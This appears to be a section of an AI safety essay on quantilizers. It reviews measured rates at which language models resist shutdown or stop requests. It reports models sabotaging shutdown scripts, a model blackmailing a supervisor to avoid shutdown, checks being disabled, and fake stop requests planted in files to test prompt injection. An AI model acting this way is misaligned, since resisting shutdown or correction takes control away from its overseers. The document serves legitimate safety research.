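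An experiment that compared a quantilizer only with Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, might find no difference. Q-learning is indifferent to interruptions in this setting because it learns the value of the best actions regardless of how interruptions alter its behaviour. The results would also depend on the human players, since people who want a high score in a game may press the button far more readily than employees would disable a real safety device.

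Experimenters could test best-of-n on language models with the inserted stop requests from Biyani and colleagues. If a score ranked every non-compliant response first, best-of-10 would raise that study's non-compliance rates from 0.8–3.6% to about 8–31%. If the score ranked compliant responses first, best-of-10 would almost never select a non-compliant one.

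## How often people and language models resist being stopped

The limits in the earlier sections used assumed base rates, such as one blocked stop order in 10,000. No sound measurement of that rate appears to exist for people. Several now exist for language models, ranging from 0% to 95% depending on the model, its instructions and what counts as resistance.

### What we know about people

Nobody seems to have published a large study of how people respond to stop orders on building sites, in control rooms or in offices. A useful one would count how many people stopped, how many carried on and how many interfered with the means of stopping them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines who has the power to stop escalators, process plants, railways and AI systems, and counts how often anyone uses it. It found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents of AI harm. A low base rate of resistance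 does not help in such cases, because there is no stop order to resist.

Perez's examples also show how hard the counting would be. Anyone can stop an escalator safely by pressing a button, but operators have to shut down a process plant in sequence. An operator who spends an hour doing this is following the order to stop, but a crude count would record that hour as continued operation.

Even good data on stop-work orders would cover a milder event than an AI shutdown. A person told to drop a task usually keeps the job and may resume the task later, whereas a shutdown can end everything an agent is doing, perhaps permanently. Dismissal is a closer match, and sabotage by dismissed employees would correspond to an agent blocking its shutdown. But employees who lose their access along with their jobs have little chance to sabotage anything, so a low rate of sabotage among them would be weak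 evidence about an agent that can reach its own off switch.

Many people presumably obey stop orders because they would be punished otherwise. This alone doesn't weaken the case for a quantilizer, which copies people's actions regardless of their reasons. But it suggests that people with little left to lose resist more often, and their situation is the most similar to that of an AI facing permanent shutdown.

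### Tests in which a model can block its own shutdown

The best-known test of language models comes from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In the 2026 version, which Thorstad describes, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, they learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems, which is blocking because the model had to get around the script.

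OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 blocked shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when they added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. It still blocked shutdown 2% of the time when told that the request took priority over every other instruction.

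Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, report a similar test by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They used a stricter measure, counting a model as compliant only if it accepted the shutdown with its next action. Looking around first or trying to submit finished answers counted as non-compliance. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

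| Version of the test | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| Told the same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but the order comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The last row gives the clearest evidence about the effect of unfinished work. With the original instructions, compliance rose from 7% to 100% when the model had nothing left to do. The instructions that put shutdown first also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which never resisted in 500 runs.

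#### What the models were doing

Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were confused about which instruction took priority, and that the test provides little evidence of a drive to survive. In the version with an advance instruction, Gemini wondered in 89% of the non-compliant runs whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. A commenter on the post compares this to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game assumes the warning is part of the game.

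Palisade disagrees in part. According to NDTV Profit's *Why Are Top AI Models Resisting Shutdown Command?* (2025), Palisade found that some models kept resisting after it had clarified the instructions, even when told that only their computer environment would shut down. It also found that models were far more likely to resist when told they would never run again. Some of the disagreement is due to how the instructions were worded. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified instructions in their own version of the test, those instructions worked less well than the ones they had written themselves.

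A commenter on their post makes a different objection, that theorists of instrumental convergence predicted this reasoning, in which a model works out that it can't finish a task if someone turns it off. The commenter argues that a clear instruction only outweighs the reasoning in one case. One of the researchers replies that a goal the user has just set, and can limit at the same time, differs from a goal that a model carries from one conversation to the next. The researcher finds only the second kind really frightening.

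The p/q limit is the same whatever the motive for resisting, but the motive affects which other situations a measured rate applies to. If unclear instructions cause the resistance, designers can lower the base rate by writing better ones. But if reasoning about unfinished work causes it, the rate will rise again wherever there is a conflict the instructions don't cover.

Thorstad points out that Palisade studied a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models. These are good reasons not to infer that AI systems in general will resist shutdown in a catastrophe. They are less reassuring to the designer of a quantilizer, who needs to know how often one particular model resists and can't average its rate with those of twelve others.

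#### Newer models and acts before the order

Later tests also found that clear instructions greatly reduce blocking but don't eliminate it. In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. The model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests when given only a warning, and in 2% when told to allow shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The newspaper doesn't report the number of tests, and the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested. Concordia AI, another Beijing firm, found that the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro resisted deactivation in some cases, as Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* reports. DeepSeek paid for that evaluation and agreed not to alter the results. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models,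 on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes acted to prevent shutdown after seeing a person press the shutdown button. Instructions to allow shutdown made this rarer in simulated trials but didn't end it.

A model may also resist before anyone orders it to stop. Thorstad recounts an experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor called off the shutdown. Most models in that study resorted to blackmail even when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would have had the same priorities. Unfinished work therefore can't explain every case, although Lynch and colleagues suspected that faulty reasoning and distrust of the scenario also contributed.

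Evidence from real use is more reassuring but gives no usable rate of resistance. Inc. Russia relays OpenAI's account of a model that was working as a researcher's assistant when it read messages saying an update might switch it off. It considered arranging its own restart, but dropped the idea, left handover notes and warned the researcher. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Some of it involved disabled checks, and Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task. That figure is a share of all monitored completions, so it doesn't measure how often the model resisted orders to stop.

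### Tests in which a model only has to stop

Biyani and colleagues provide the largest set of figures on how often models continue after being asked to stop. They took 50 tasks or recorded sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) and SWE-chat (developers' real conversations with coding agents). They inserted six kinds of stop request at ten points in each task or session, which gives 3,000 responses per model and collection, and 63,000 in all. The models could check a digital signature to verify whether a request came from the trusted operator.

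A smaller set of runs, with 300 responses per model, had no trusted operator and no signature to check. The table gives the percentage of responses in which each model failed to stop.

| Model | SWE-bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench | Terminal-Bench, no signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 6.1 | 11.7 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 29.1 |
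| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 0 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0 | 23.0 |

Unfinished work also affects whether models comply with requests to stop. In 26% to 34% of the non-compliant responses, depending on the collection, the model put the task first or described it as nearly done. In all three collections, models resisted least when the request said the task had been cancelled, perhaps because there was nothing left to finish. A warning that the token budget was nearly used up sometimes made models more resistant. For example, Kimi K3 treated one such order to stop as a reason to work faster.

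On Terminal-Bench, 39% of the non-compliant responses called the request suspicious, so not every failure to stop is defiance. An agent that obeys every stop request it reads would be easy to sabotage. The researchers demonstrated this by planting fake stop requests in files the models had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fakes and Grok 4.6 for 15, whereas Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. A designer who picked the model that stops most readily could end up with one that strangers can switch off.

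Some models resisted requests they had confirmed as genuine. Such resistance accounts for 61% of the non-compliance on SWE-chat, or about 0.9% of all responses there. It accounts for about 0.4% of all responses on Terminal-Bench and 0.2% on SWE-bench.

None of these figures includes blocking. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop.

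### Which model could serve as the base distribution

Developers trained all of these models to predict text and then trained them further as assistants, in part by reinforcement learning on completing tasks. A quantilizer meant to copy people would more naturally sample from a model that has only learned to predict text. No one appears to have published a rate of shutdown resistance for such a model.

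Palisade thinks reinforcement learning is the most likely cause of the resistance it found. According to NDTV Profit, Palisade suspects this training teaches some models to put completing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully, but says this needs further work. The effect of unfinished tasks fits the hypothesis, but it would also fit a model that had picked up the same habit from human writing. Comparing fully trained models doesn't help much to identify the cause, because they differ in size, data and many other ways. Developers can also reward a model for stopping when told, so further training could raise or lower the rate of resistance.

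If Palisade is right, the choice of model matters as much as the choice of q. Suppose a predictive model blocks one stop order in 1,000, and reinforcement learning raises this to one in 50. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that samples from the model trained with reinforcement learning can block up to 20% of stop orders. With the predictive model, q would have to be 0.005 to allow the same rate.

One weakness of a purely predictive model is that its training data includes a lot of text about AI. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that training on text about misbehaving AIs can make a model more likely to resist being stopped, though they did not test this directly. The prompt probably matters too. A model asked to continue a scene about an employee who has been told to stop may predict that the employee complies. The same model may predict resistance in a scene about an AI that is about to be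 shut down, because AIs in such stories often resist.

The comparison would not be hard to make with an open model whose developers have released both versions. The sessions that Biyani and colleagues used don't have to come from the model being tested, so an experimenter could rewrite them as scenes about a human programmer, sample thousands of continuations from each version, and count how many show the programmer not stopping. Until someone does this, designers will have measured rates only for assistants.

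### What the measured rates allow

The table takes the measured rates at face value and applies the p/q limit to them. A quantilizer reaches this limit if resisting scores highest. The rates for carrying on come from Terminal-Bench with a signature to check.

| Model and situation | Measured rate | Limit at q = 0.1 | Limit at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocking** | | | |
| o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, not told to comply | 88–95% | 100% | 100% |
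| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, warned of shutdown | 39% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, told to allow shutdown | 2% | 20% | 100% |
| o3, told to comply | 2% | 20% | 100% |
| **Carrying on** | | | |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 85% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 39% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 11% | 100% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 4% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3% | 30% |

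At q = 0.01 the limit rules nothing out for any model that resists 1% of the time or more. Only Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 resist less often than that, and Fable 5's rate rounds to zero. At q = 0.1 their limits are 4% or less, which an operator might accept as the chance that a model carries on when told to stop. Without the signature check, Fable 5's limit at q = 0.1 rises from under 1% to 100%, and GPT-5.6-Sol's from 3% to 37%. Much of the protection therefore comes from telling the model clearly who may stop it, and a quantilizer working without such a check would lose that part.

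A 20% limit on blocking protects a shutdown switch poorly. The hope for quantilizers was that sabotage would be far rarer than ordinary delay, as in the earlier example of 1,000 responses. The two kinds of test differ too much to show whether this is true of language models. In the tests that allow blocking, the shutdown directly interferes with the task and the models are mostly older, while the tests of whether a model carries on give it no way to block the shutdown.

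Failure rates can also be much higher than average in some situations. Across all requests on SWE-chat, Kimi K3 failed to stop 1.8% of the time, so a quantilizer based on it with q = 0.1 would fail at most 18% of the time. When the request cited a production incident, the rate was 7.4% and the limit 74%. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 1.6% near the beginning of a recording to 6.1% near the end, so the same quantilizer could be nearly four times as likely to fail to stop late in a job.

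### What a run of perfect compliance shows

The best results in these tests are zero observed cases of resistance, but the true rate may still be above zero. If a model resists with probability p on each run, independently, the chance of seeing no resistance in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no resistance in n runs can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n.

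Dividing that rate by the highest rate of resistance the operators will tolerate gives the smallest q they can justify.

| Runs with no resistance | Rate not ruled out | Smallest q, tolerating 1% | Smallest q, tolerating 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1 | None |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3 | None |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1,000 compliant runs thus justify a q of 0.3 for operators who tolerate resistance in 1% of cases, and o3's 500 justify a q of 0.6. Neither model has enough runs for operators who tolerate only 0.1%, even if the agent purely imitated the model. The 300,000 runs in the last row are three times the number that Laplace's rule gave in an earlier section, because Laplace's rule gives a best estimate and the rule used here gives an upper limit.

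The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but in Biyani and colleagues' data they aren't. Four models always stopped on SWE-chat, in 3,000 responses each, but those responses come from only 50 sessions. If a model tended to give the same answer throughout a session, the effective number of runs would be closer to 50, and the highest rate of resistance not ruled out would be about 6% instead of 0.1%. At q = 0.1, the upper limit for a quantilizer would then be about 60% instead of 1%. The researchers recalculate the rate many times from random selections of tasks, but this can't show the added uncertainty when a model never resisted. For Grok 4.6 on SWE-bench without a signature, their method gives a range from 0% to 0%, because every selection contains only zeros.

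More runs also can't make up for testing the wrong situations. The thousand runs on Gemini all used one set of maths problems and one wording of the order, so they give a fairly precise rate for that situation but little evidence about any other. The models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Two other language models judged how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation, and their scores averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. The SWE-chat score is close to the 0.81 they gave to transcripts from real use, so its rates are probably the better guide to real use, at least for coding.

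Designers can calculate the probability of a particular response without enormous samples, even if it is one in a billion, because a language model assigns a probability to every word it might produce. This would work for a known method of blocking, but p is the total probability of every method in every possible wording, and nobody can list them all.

No such shortcut exists for people. If operators wanted q = 0.1 and would accept the agent blocking one stop order in 1,000, they would need records of about 30,000 stop orders given to people who could have interfered but never did. They would need a separate set of records for each kind of situation in which the agent might have to stop.
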